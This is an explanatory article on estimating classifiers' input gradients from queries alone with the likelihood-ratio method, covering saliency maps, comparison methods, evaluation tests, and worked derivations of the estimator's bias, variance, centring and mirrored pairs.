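# Likelihood-ratio estimation of input gradients for explaining classifiers

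## Input gradients, saliency maps and models that can only be queried

Likelihood-ratio estimation of input gradients is a way to explain a single decision of a classifier without looking inside it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually after learning from labelled examples. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, or loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay or default. It computes a number for every class and picks the class with the highest number. The class score, written f(x), is the number for the class to be explained, where x is the input as a list of features, such as the brightness of each pixel or an applicant's age and income. The class score may be a probability between 0 and 1, or a logit, which is the unbounded number that a neural network computes just before converting its outputs into probabilities.

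Many explanations of single decisions start from the input gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the class score f(x) with respect to each feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes slightly.

### A three-pixel image

Take a grey image of three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier whose logit for "cat" is

f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0x₃ + 1.

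A classifier gives the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) a class score of 1.4. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 1.42, and brightening the second by 0.01 lowers it to 1.37. Changing the third pixel has no effect. The input gradient is therefore (2, −3, 0). A saliency map shows the absolute values, (2, 3, 0), as a picture in which the second pixel is brightest and the third is black.

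In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps for a deep image classifier. They started from a linear score like the one above, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest in absolute value. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map by the gradient of the class score.

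The gradient depends on both the image and the choice of score. If the three-pixel classifier reports a probability instead of a logit, its score for the same image is 0.80 and the gradient shrinks to about (0.32, −0.48, 0). For the image (1, 0, 0.9), the probability of a cat is 0.95 and the gradient is only (0.09, −0.14, 0). The pixels' relative effects are the same as before, but the probability has little room left to rise. This effect, called saturation, is one reason why a small derivative does not prove that a feature is unimportant. In a related point, Covert and Lee (2022) note in their lecture slides *Propagation-based explanations* that a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which need not match the effect of removing the feature.

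### Backpropagation, and models that do not allow it

A neural network computes its score through a long sequence of simple operations, each with a known derivative. Backpropagation first runs the network from input to output (a forward pass) and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the output, multiplying and adding derivatives according to the chain rule. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the network's weights. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) note in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the same backward pass also yields the gradient with respect to the inputs.

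Backpropagation computes the gradient with at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one run of the model, however many inputs there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle". Estimating the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring the score takes one forward pass per feature, plus one for the unchanged input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so a single saliency map would need 150,529 forward passes.

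Backpropagation needs access to every step of a model's computation, which many classifiers do not provide. A company that sells access to a model typically returns the model's outputs but not its weights. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, call this black-box or query-level access, meaning that the user can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the user can also inspect the model's internals.

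A tree ensemble presents a different problem, even when its owner can read all of its code. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the income above 30,000?". The resulting score changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them, leaving no useful gradient to propagate. Other systems combine an ordinary neural network with an operation that rounds numbers, looks something up in a table or calls an outside service. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) write in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* that any black-box module in a model obstructs the gradient computation, because the chain rule no longer applies.

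### Finding the gradient with noise

Forward passes are still possible in all of these cases, and they carry information about the gradient. The idea is to perturb all the features at once, at random, many times over, and to see which noise goes with a higher score. Here are four noisy copies of the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), whose own class score is the logit 1.4:

| Noise on pixel 1 | Noise on pixel 2 | Noise on pixel 3 | Class score |
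|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 1.9 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.9 |

The copies with a brighter first pixel score 1.6 on average, and those with a darker one average 1.2. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by the 0.2 change in brightness gives a slope of 2. The same calculation gives −3 for the second pixel and 0 for the third. This recovers the gradient from four forward passes, without using the formula.

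The example is easier than a real case because its four noise patterns balance exactly. Whenever one pixel is brighter, each of the others is brighter half the time and darker half the time. Random noise balances only roughly, so some of the second pixel's effect gets added to the estimate for the first, and it takes more copies to average out this error. With thousands of pixels, the error is large.

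The likelihood-ratio estimator multiplies each noise vector by the class score of the input with that noise added, averages the products and divides by the square of the noise scale. The noise scale, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise on each feature, and the sample count, n, is the number of noisy copies of the input. Each copy requires one query to the model, and commercial providers usually charge for queries.

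### The true gradient and the smoothed gradient

The true gradient consists of the derivatives at the input itself, as computed by backpropagation. The likelihood-ratio estimator estimates the smoothed gradient, which is the average of the true gradient over noisy copies of the input. The two are identical for the linear logit above because its slope is the same everywhere. For most classifiers, they differ by an amount that depends on the noise scale.

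The smoothed gradient can also be understood through a smoothed model, whose score for an input is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, show that under mild conditions the smoothed gradient equals the gradient of this smoothed model. Staircase functions fail those conditions, and for them only the smoothed model is useful. For example, a tree that gives a score of 1 to incomes above 30,000 and 0 to the rest has a derivative of zero at an income of 29,000. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2,000, however, about 31% of the noisy copies land above the threshold, and at an income of 29,500 about 40% do. The average score therefore rises with income, and the likelihood-ratio estimator estimates that slope.

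Researchers disagree about whether the gradient at a single point or a local average makes the better explanation. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a path between two images that a person could not tell apart, and found that they fluctuated strongly. They argued that the gradient at a single point therefore means less than a local average. On that view, an estimate that differs from the true gradient is not necessarily in error. Someone who wants to know exactly how the model behaves at a particular input would count the difference as an error. Comparisons between estimated and backpropagated gradients therefore depend on which gradient serves as the standard.

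When an estimate is repeated many times with fresh noise, its variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average, and its bias is the gap between that average and the quantity being estimated. Using more samples reduces the variance but not the bias. The bias depends on which gradient is the target, so an estimator can have no bias for the smoothed gradient and a large bias for the true one.

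Researchers often compare two whole maps using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the maps point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For example, an estimate of (1.5, −2.5, 1) for the true gradient (2, −3, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.94. Cosine similarity depends on the pattern of a map but not its overall scale, so doubling every entry of the estimate would still give 0.94.

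### Four methods for comparison

**SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes the gradient at each copy by backpropagation and averages the results. This estimates the smoothed gradient directly but requires white-box access. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses nearly the same settings. Some versions average the absolute values of the derivatives, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

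*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses saturation with **Integrated Gradients**. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from the reference. The resulting attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference. For the three-pixel logit and a black reference image, they are (1, −0.6, 0), which sum to 0.4. The first pixel now outranks the second.

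**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, only needs to query the classifier. For images, it groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels, greys out random selections of them and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original image, and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

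**RISE** (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) also works from queries alone. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's value, leaving aside the masks' soft edges, as the mean score over the images that kept that pixel. The method resembles the likelihood-ratio estimator, but it does not estimate a gradient, because a mask can remove a pixel entirely, whereas small noise only shifts it.

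### The deletion and insertion tests

Nobody has a correct saliency map for a real photograph to compare others with. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that need only the classifier and the map. The deletion test goes as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
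3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, such as zero, and record the probability again.
4. Carry on down the ranking, a fixed number of pixels at a time, until the whole image is blank.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A good map gives the highest ranks to the pixels the classifier relies on, so the probability should fall sharply early on and the area should be small. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance. The probability should then rise early, so a large area is better.

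Insertion uses a blurred canvas because pixels pasted onto a plain one form shapes with sharp edges, and the classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring makes such mistakes less likely. It is not used for deletion because blurring small regions removes too little, and a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. These choices affect the scores and differ between studies. Zhang and colleagues, for example, insert pixels into a blank image. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to tests that alter pixels in this way, arguing that a score may drop merely because the network has never seen such images in training.

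## A one-feature classifier: how the estimator works and what the noise scale does

A classifier simple enough to differentiate on paper needs no deletion or insertion test, because anyone can work out the correct gradient and compare an estimate with it directly. Take a lender's model with a single feature x, the applicant's income above or below 30,000, in units of 10,000. Its class score is the probability that the applicant will repay:

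f(x) = Φ(4x)

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below u. The score rises along an S-shaped curve as x increases. An applicant who earns 30,000 has x = 0 and a score of 0.5, and one who earns 37,500 has x = 0.75 and a score of 0.9987.

The derivative is f′(x) = 4φ(4x), where φ is the standard normal density. It equals 1.60 at x = 0 and 0.018 at x = 0.75. An extra 100 of income therefore raises the first applicant's probability by about 0.016 and the second's by about 0.0002.

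### Deriving the estimator

The derivation starts from the smoothed score F(x), the average of f(x + z) over Gaussian noise z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It finds the slope of F without differentiating f. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives the steps for a general random system. The steps for noise on an input are below, where p(z) is the density of the noise and E is the average over it.

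1. Write the average as an integral: F(x) = ∫ f(x + z) p(z) dz.
2. Substitute y = x + z, the noisy copy itself: F(x) = ∫ f(y) p(y − x) dy. Now x appears only in the noise density, which has a known formula, and no longer inside the classifier.
3. Differentiate inside the integral: F′(x) = ∫ f(y) [∂p(y − x)/∂x] dy.
4. The derivative of ln p is the derivative of p divided by p. Replace ∂p/∂x by p × ∂ln p/∂x: F′(x) = ∫ f(y) [∂ln p(y − x)/∂x] p(y − x) dy. This is again an average over noisy copies, and the factor in square brackets is the score function.
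5. For Gaussian noise, ln p(y − x) is −(y − x)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to x is (y − x)/σ², or z/σ². Hence F′(x) = E[f(x + z) z/σ²].
6. Replace the exact average by the mean over n random draws:

estimate = (1/(nσ²)) Σ f(x + zᵢ) zᵢ

With many features, z is a vector and the formula stays the same.

The name "likelihood ratio" comes from another way to reach step 5. Suppose that x = 0 and σ = 0.25, and that one noisy copy lands at 0.30. If the input had been 0.01 instead of 0, the density at 0.30 would have been higher by a factor of 1.0483, which is the likelihood ratio. Weighting each existing copy's score by its ratio gives the average score at the shifted input without new queries to the model. For this copy, subtracting 1 from the ratio and dividing by the shift gives 4.83, which approaches z/σ² = 4.8 as the shift shrinks.

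A third interpretation uses only elementary statistics. Because the noise has mean zero, E[f(x + z) z] is the covariance between the score and the noise. Dividing it by σ², the noise variance, gives the slope of the regression line of score on noise.

### Five noise draws by hand

Here are five draws for the applicant at x = 0, with σ = 0.25, which is noise of 2,500 in income.

| Noise z | Class score Φ(4z) | Weight z/σ² | Score × weight |
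|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | 0.885 | +4.8 | +4.25 |
| −0.10 | 0.345 | −1.6 | −0.55 |
| +0.05 | 0.579 | +0.8 | +0.46 |
| −0.35 | 0.081 | −5.6 | −0.45 |
| +0.20 | 0.788 | +3.2 | +2.52 |

The products add up to 6.23, and their mean, 1.25, is the estimate. It is reasonably close to the smoothed gradient of 1.13 and the true gradient of 1.60, but mostly by luck. If the last draw had been −0.20 instead of +0.20, the estimate would have been 0.61.

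Part of the 1.25 comes from an imbalance in the draws rather than from the slope. The five draws average +0.02 instead of zero, so a classifier that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would still have produced an estimate of 0.5 × 0.02/0.0625 = 0.16. Less noise makes this error larger. Shrinking all five draws and σ by a factor of 25, to σ = 0.01, gives an estimate of 5.35, of which 4.00 comes from the imbalance.

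### Which gradient the estimator targets

Step 5 shows that the estimator is correct on average for the slope of the smoothed score. Integration by parts shows why this slope equals the smoothed gradient:

E[f′(x + z)] = ∫ f′(x + z) p(z) dz = [f(x + z) p(z)] − ∫ f(x + z) p′(z) dz

The term in square brackets is the value of f(x + z) p(z) at plus infinity minus its value at minus infinity. If it is zero, only the last integral remains. For Gaussian noise, p′(z) = −(z/σ²) p(z), which turns that integral into E[f(x + z) z/σ²], the expected value of the estimator.

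Zhang and colleagues prove this for any number of features, on the condition that f(x + z) p(z) tends to zero as the noise z grows. Probabilities meet this condition because they never exceed 1 and the Gaussian density falls to zero. Logits that grow in proportion to the input also meet it, because the Gaussian density falls much faster than they rise. The proof also needs a score without jumps, so it does not cover staircase functions, even though they satisfy Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the model is differentiable almost everywhere.

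Step 3 swaps a derivative and an integral, which is not always valid. Mohamed and colleagues list three conditions for this swap. In our notation, the noise density must be smooth in x, the product of score and density must be integrable and differentiable, and a single integrable function must bound the size of the product's derivative for all x. Gaussian noise and a bounded score satisfy all three.

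The formula fails for uniform noise. If z is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, its density is flat there, so the log density has a derivative of zero and the formula returns 0 for every classifier. The correct slope of the smoothed score at x = 0 is Φ(2) − Φ(−2) = 0.95. All of that slope comes from the jumps in the density at the two ends of the interval, which the formula leaves out. In a textbook example that Mohamed and colleagues repeat, where the parameter is the upper end of a uniform distribution, the formula gives −1/2 instead of the correct +1/2.

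With Gaussian noise, the estimator is unbiased for the smoothed gradient for any number of samples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased for the true gradient and point out that this bias vanishes as σ approaches zero.

A pathwise estimator such as SmoothGrad has the same target, because it averages f′(x + z) directly. What differs is the variance. For a single noisy copy at x = 0, the two compare as follows:

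| Noise scale σ | Variance, likelihood-ratio | Variance, pathwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Backpropagated gradients are far better at small noise scales but worse by σ = 2, where the classifier's rise is narrow compared with the noise. Most copies then land where the derivative is almost zero and a few land where it is near 1.6, while the scores always stay between 0 and 1. Mohamed and colleagues saw similar reversals when they made other functions sharper, and concluded that no ranking of the estimators holds in general. Arya, Huot and colleagues (2026) likewise base *GradInf*, a system for building gradient estimators, on the observation that no single estimator works well in all settings.

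### From queues to classifiers

The method is much older than its use on classifiers. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when Miller used it to design stable nuclear reactors and Rubinstein used it in early work on optimisation by random sampling. In the 1980s it became a tool for simulating queues. In *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, Glynn (1987) studied how the long-run cost of a single-server queue changes with the server's speed, which a manager can choose. The service times are random, with a density that depends on the speed. Weighting each simulated cost by the derivative of the log density makes it possible to estimate the change in cost from runs at a single speed. A later article, *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* (Glynn, 1990), opens with the example of a computer that sends a fraction of its jobs to one of two devices. The designer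 wants to find the fraction that minimises the time a job spends in the system.

Rubinstein and Kreimer called it the score function method, while Glynn, like Reiman and Weiss, called it the likelihood ratio method, and both names are still used. *A Unified View of the IPA, SF, and LR Gradient Estimation Techniques* (L'Ecuyer, 1990) connected it to the pathwise approach, which is a degenerate special case under a suitable description of the randomness.

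The same formula arose in machine learning from work on learning by trial and error with rewards. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) studies networks whose units choose their outputs at random and then receive a reward. Its algorithms, named REINFORCE, change each network weight in proportion to the reward times the derivative of the log probability of the chosen output. For a unit that draws its output y from a Gaussian with mean μ, the derivative with respect to μ is (y − μ)/σ², which is the weight z/σ² from step 5.

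Peng, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *A New Likelihood Ratio Method for Training Artificial Neural Networks*, used the method to train networks without backpropagation. They added noise to the signals passing between neurons, so the loss and activation functions did not have to be continuous. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One Forward is Enough for Neural Network Training via Likelihood Ratio Method*, extended this to convolutional, recurrent, graph and spiking networks. They warned that the correlation between noise and loss becomes too weak to detect when the noise has very many dimensions. An overlapping team, Zhang and colleagues, then moved the noise to the input and used the result to make saliency maps.

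"Unbiased" came to mean something different in practice when the method moved from queues to classifiers. Customers' service times really are random, so the manager wants to know the average over them, and nobody has to pick a noise scale. The literature therefore describes the method as unbiased. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) does so under suitable regularity conditions, but cautions that the variance can be high. Li, Lam and Peng (2026), in *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, contrast it with finite differences, which estimate a slope from the change in output over a small step and have a bias that depends on the step size.

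A typical classifier, by contrast, always gives the same score for the same input, so the person who wants the explanation has to add the noise. The noise scale is like the step size in a finite difference, in that the user has to choose it and it is a source of bias in estimating the true gradient.

### Bias: lower peaks and higher tails

The classifier Φ(4x) is convenient because its smoothed gradient has an exact formula. By definition, Φ(4(x + z)) is the probability that a standard normal variable u falls below 4x + 4z, or equivalently that u − 4z falls below 4x. The variable u − 4z is normal with variance 1 + 16σ². Writing s for the square root of 1 + 16σ², the smoothed score and its slope are

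F(x) = Φ(4x/s) and F′(x) = (4/s) φ(4x/s)

Smoothing thus leaves an S-shaped curve of the same family, only stretched sideways by the factor s.

| Noise scale σ | Stretch s | Gradient at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true gradient) | 1 | 1.60 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 4.12 | 0.39 | 0.297 |

At σ = 0.25, the smoothed gradient is 29% too low at x = 0 and nearly seven times the true value at x = 0.75. The comparison between the two applicants changes even more. According to the true gradient, income matters 90 times as much for the first applicant as for the second, but this factor falls to 9.5 at σ = 0.25 and to 1.3 at σ = 1.

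The bias changes sign because the derivative is a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. At the top of the bell every neighbouring point is lower, so averaging over neighbours lowers the value. In the tail, averaging raises the value, because points nearer the centre are much higher while points further out can only be slightly lower. For example, moving one standard deviation of the noise inward from x = 0.75 gives x = 0.5, where the derivative is 0.216, and moving the same distance outward gives x = 1, where it is 0.0005. The mean of those two derivatives is 0.108, about six times the true value at x = 0.75.

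A Taylor expansion turns this into a formula. Near x,

f′(x + z) ≈ f′(x) + z f″(x) + ½z² f‴(x)

Averaging over the noise removes the term in z and replaces z² with σ², so the bias is approximately (σ²/2) f‴(x). With several features, it is approximately (σ²/2)∇(Δf), where ∇ is the gradient and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each feature.

For the lender's model, f‴(x) = 64(16x² − 1) φ(4x), which is negative for x between −0.25 and 0.25 and positive outside. At x = 0 it equals −25.5, so the predicted bias is −0.128 for σ = 0.1 (exact value −0.114) and −0.80 for σ = 0.25 (exact value −0.47). At x = 0.75 it equals 2.27, so the predicted bias is +0.011 for σ = 0.1 (exact value +0.013) and +0.071 for σ = 0.25 (exact value +0.101). The approximation is good only while the noise is small compared with the width of the classifier's rise. It also locates the sign change only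 roughly, since for σ = 0.25 the exact bias changes sign at x = 0.29 rather than 0.25.

The second applicant's score is saturated, and the derivative of 0.018 does little to show that the same applicant would have had a fifty-fifty score with an income 7,500 lower. The smoothed gradient reflects some of that change, but there is no natural choice of σ. At x = 0.75 the smoothed gradient rises with σ to a maximum of 0.32 at about σ = 0.71 and then falls towards zero, so its value depends on how wide a range of incomes σ treats as nearby.

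### Variance and the best noise scale

Less noise reduces the bias and increases the variance. For a single noisy copy, the variance of f(x + z) z/σ² is E[f(x + z)² z²]/σ⁴ minus the square of the smoothed gradient. Expanding f around x, with E[z²] = σ² and E[z⁴] = 3σ⁴, gives for small σ

variance ≈ (1/n) [f²/σ² + 2f′² + 3f f″]

for the mean of n copies, where f and its derivatives are all taken at x. Zhang and colleagues derive the many-feature version from a linear approximation of the model, which leaves out the f″ term. That term is zero at x = 0 in any case.

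The first part, f²/(nσ²), is the problem seen in the five draws. Random noise never averages exactly zero, and the estimator multiplies this nonzero average by the score and divides it by σ². At x = 0 and σ = 0.1, this contributes 25 of the total single-copy variance of 28.8. It depends on how high the score is, not how steeply it changes, so adding a positive constant to every score would make the estimate noisier without changing the gradient. The estimate is therefore noisier for the second applicant, whose score is close to 1, than for the first. With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.1, the estimate at x = 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.31, while the true gradient is 0.018. Centring removes this part of the variance by subtracting f(x) from every score. The figures here are for the estimator without centring.

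The next table gives the estimator's exact bias and standard deviation at x = 0 with 1,000 noisy copies. The true gradient there is 1.60. The typical error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the squared bias plus the variance.

| Noise scale σ | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.001 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.05 | −0.031 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | −0.114 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
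| 0.25 | −0.467 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 1 | −1.209 | 0.02 | 1.21 |

With σ = 0.01 the estimator has almost no bias, but its typical error is as large as the gradient itself, which makes it useless. With σ = 1 the estimates vary very little from run to run but are off by three quarters of the gradient's true value.

Calculus gives the best compromise. Keeping only the terms that depend on σ to leading order,

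mean squared error ≈ f²/(nσ²) + (σ⁴/4) f‴²

Setting the derivative of the mean squared error with respect to σ to zero gives σ⁶ = 2f²/(n f‴²), so the best noise scale is proportional to n^(−1/6). Substituting this scale gives a mean squared error of (3/4) f‴² σ⁴, which is proportional to n^(−2/3). Two thirds of this error is variance and one third is squared bias.

For the first applicant and 1,000 copies, the formula gives σ = 0.096. The exact minimum is near 0.10, where the typical error is 0.20, or 13% of the true gradient. Halving the typical error takes eight times as many samples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. With a million copies, the formula gives σ = 0.03, and the typical error falls to about 0.02. If the goal is instead to estimate the smoothed gradient at a fixed σ, the mean squared error is all variance and falls in proportion to 1/n.

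Finite differences behave in the same way when a model's output is random. Li and colleagues give the bias of a two-sided difference with step δ as approximately f‴δ²/6, and its random error is proportional to 1/δ. *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations* (2020) notes that the mean squared error therefore falls more slowly than 1/n and that the step needs tuning. The lender's model, however, has no randomness in its output. Two queries, at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01, give a slope of 1.595, which is closer to the true value than an estimate from a million noisy copies would typically be. Random noise is a poor way to find a gradient with one feature, so any case for using it has to come from inputs with many features.

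The formula for the best σ is also hard to use in practice because it contains f‴(x), and a user who does not know the first derivative is unlikely to know the third. The best value differs between inputs. With 1,000 copies, the formula gives σ = 0.27 for the second applicant, nearly three times the value for the first. Even with a good choice of σ = 0.25, the typical error for the second applicant is 0.16, about nine times the true gradient.

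Li and colleagues had the same problem with a simulated queue. They tried three step sizes over a range of arrival rates, and none did well throughout. They therefore use a small part of the samples to roughly estimate the unknown quantities, set the step from that pilot estimate, and use the remaining samples to estimate the gradient. They prove that for large samples the resulting error is, to first order, the same as if the best step had been known in advance.

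Their proof is for finite differences, but the error formula above has the same form, and a rough estimate is enough to choose a good σ here too. One query gives f(x), so only f‴(x) has to be estimated, and the best σ varies with the cube root of f‴(x). A pilot estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts σ by about a quarter and, to leading order, raises the typical error by at most 12%.

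## A linear score on a 224 by 224 image: how many noisy copies are needed

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 features, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In this section "pixel" means one of those 150,528 values. Suppose that the class score is linear in all of them:

f(x) = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_d x_d + b

No serious image classifier is linear, but the linear case isolates the problem of variance. The gradient is the same list g = (g₁, …, g_d) everywhere, so smoothing cannot change it. The likelihood-ratio estimator therefore has no bias at any noise scale, and all of its error comes from variance.

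The running example has pixel values between 0 and 1, a logit of 10 for the image, noise with σ = 0.1, and a gradient of length 10. The length, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, so a typical derivative is 10/√150,528, or 0.026. Adding noise to all the pixels at once typically changes the score by σ‖g‖ = 1, so most noisy copies score between 8 and 12.

### The error at one pixel

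Write each noise value as zᵢ = σuᵢ, where uᵢ is a standard normal variable. A noisy copy scores f(x) + σ(g₁u₁ + … + g_d u_d), and the estimator multiplies this by zᵢ/σ² = uᵢ/σ. One copy therefore contributes the following to the estimate for pixel i:

f(x)uᵢ/σ + gᵢuᵢ² + uᵢ × (sum of gⱼuⱼ over all other pixels j)

The middle term averages gᵢ, the correct answer, and the other two average zero. The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. They are f(x)²/σ² for the first, 2gᵢ² for the second (the square of a standard normal variable has variance 2) and ‖g‖² − gᵢ² for the third. For the mean of n copies, this gives

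variance at pixel i = (1/n) [f(x)²/σ² + ‖g‖² + gᵢ²]

The first part, f(x)²/σ², is the error from unbalanced noise that already dominated in the lender's model. In the running example it equals 10,000.

The second part, ‖g‖², equals 100 and comes almost entirely from the other 150,527 pixels, whose effects get mixed into the estimate for pixel i. The lender's model had only one feature, so its estimate had no such error. The last part, gᵢ², is about 0.0007, which is negligible.

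With 1,000 copies, the estimate at each pixel has a standard deviation of 3.18, more than 120 times the typical derivative of 0.026. Without the first part, the standard deviation would be 0.32, still about 12 times the typical derivative. Zhang and colleagues call the variance "unbearable" for inputs of this kind, so they add noise to one block of the image at a time.

### From pixel errors to cosine similarity

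A map can be useful even if every pixel is unreliable, as long as the overall pattern is right. Cosine similarity measures how accurate the pattern is, and it can be derived from the variances in three steps.

1. The estimate is correct on average, so the sum of its products with the true derivatives averages ‖g‖².
2. Its squared length averages ‖g‖² plus the variances of all d pixels, which add up to (1/n)[d f(x)²/σ² + (d + 1)‖g‖²].
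3. Dividing the first quantity by the two lengths gives

cosine ≈ √( n / (n + d + 1 + d f(x)²/(σ²‖g‖²)) )

The result is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. With this many pixels the difference is small. Centring, which subtracts f(x) from every score, removes the last term in the denominator and leaves

cosine ≈ √( n / (n + d + 1) )

The centred formula depends only on the number of copies and the number of pixels. For the running example, the two formulas give:

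| Noisy copies n | Cosine, centred | Cosine, not centred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.081 |

Two unrelated random maps of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. A centred estimate from 1,000 copies has a much higher cosine with the true gradient, so it does contain information about the gradient, but it would look like noise. Even with 10,000 copies, the true gradient makes up only about 6% of the map's squared length.

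A cosine of 0.9 requires n = (0.81/0.19)(d + 1), or about 640,000 copies. A machine that classifies 1,000 images a second takes just under 11 minutes to process them for a single explanation. Without centring, the same cosine requires about 65 million copies, or 18 hours.

Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind barely reduces the variance. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives the lowest variance that any random perturbation can reach when an estimator compares one perturbed score with the unperturbed one. For an unbiased estimator, this minimum, summed over all pixels, approaches (d − 1)‖g‖² per copy as the step shrinks. Gaussian noise gives (d + 1)‖g‖², so the best choice lowers the variance by only two parts in 150,529. Noise vectors that all have the same length achieve this reduction.

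*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) draws the step size at random from a shrinking sequence to cancel the bias that a fixed step would cause. A linear score has no such bias, so its 640,000 copies are needed only to reduce variance.

### Centring

The centred estimator is

(1/(nσ²)) Σ [f(x + zₖ) − f(x)] zₖ

where zₖ is the noise vector of copy k. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected value alone, because the constant times the noise averages zero. The cost is one additional forward pass, for the unchanged image, however many copies there are. The constant need not be exact: subtracting 9.5 instead of 10 in the running example would reduce the first part of the variance from 10,000 to 25. Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate, and Arya and colleagues list the score-function estimator with control variates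 among the established methods that their system can reproduce.

For a linear score, f(x + z) − f(x) and z are both proportional to σ, so dividing their product by σ² removes the noise scale from the estimate. A smaller σ therefore no longer inflates the variance.

In the lender's model, where the score is curved, centring reduces the typical error at x = 0 from 1.58 to 0.07 with σ = 0.01 and 1,000 copies. Centring also removes the trade-off between bias and variance that set the best noise scale in that model, because a user can remove the bias by making σ very small without increasing the variance.

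The limit on σ now comes from the precision of the scores. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied gradient estimates for functions whose computed values have an error of at most ε. Their bound on the variance of the centred estimator has a gradient term, a curvature term that grows with σ², and a term proportional to ε²/σ², which becomes large when σ is small.

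Suppose a service reports the logit in the running example to two decimal places. With σ = 0.1, the scores vary by about 1 and the rounding hardly matters. With σ = 0.0001, they vary by about 0.001, so almost every score rounds to 10.00 and the centred estimate is zero.

### Mirrored pairs

Mirrored pairs use every noise vector twice, once added to the image and once subtracted from it:

(1/(2mσ²)) Σ [f(x + zₖ) − f(x − zₖ)] zₖ

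for m pairs, which take 2m forward passes. The height of the score cancels within each pair, so there is nothing left for centring to remove.

With a linear score, f(x + z) − f(x − z) is exactly twice f(x + z) − f(x), so a mirrored pair gives the same information as one centred copy but takes twice as many forward passes. With 10,000 passes, the cosine is 0.18 for mirrored pairs and 0.25 for centring. Mirrored pairs need about 1.28 million passes to reach a cosine of 0.9.

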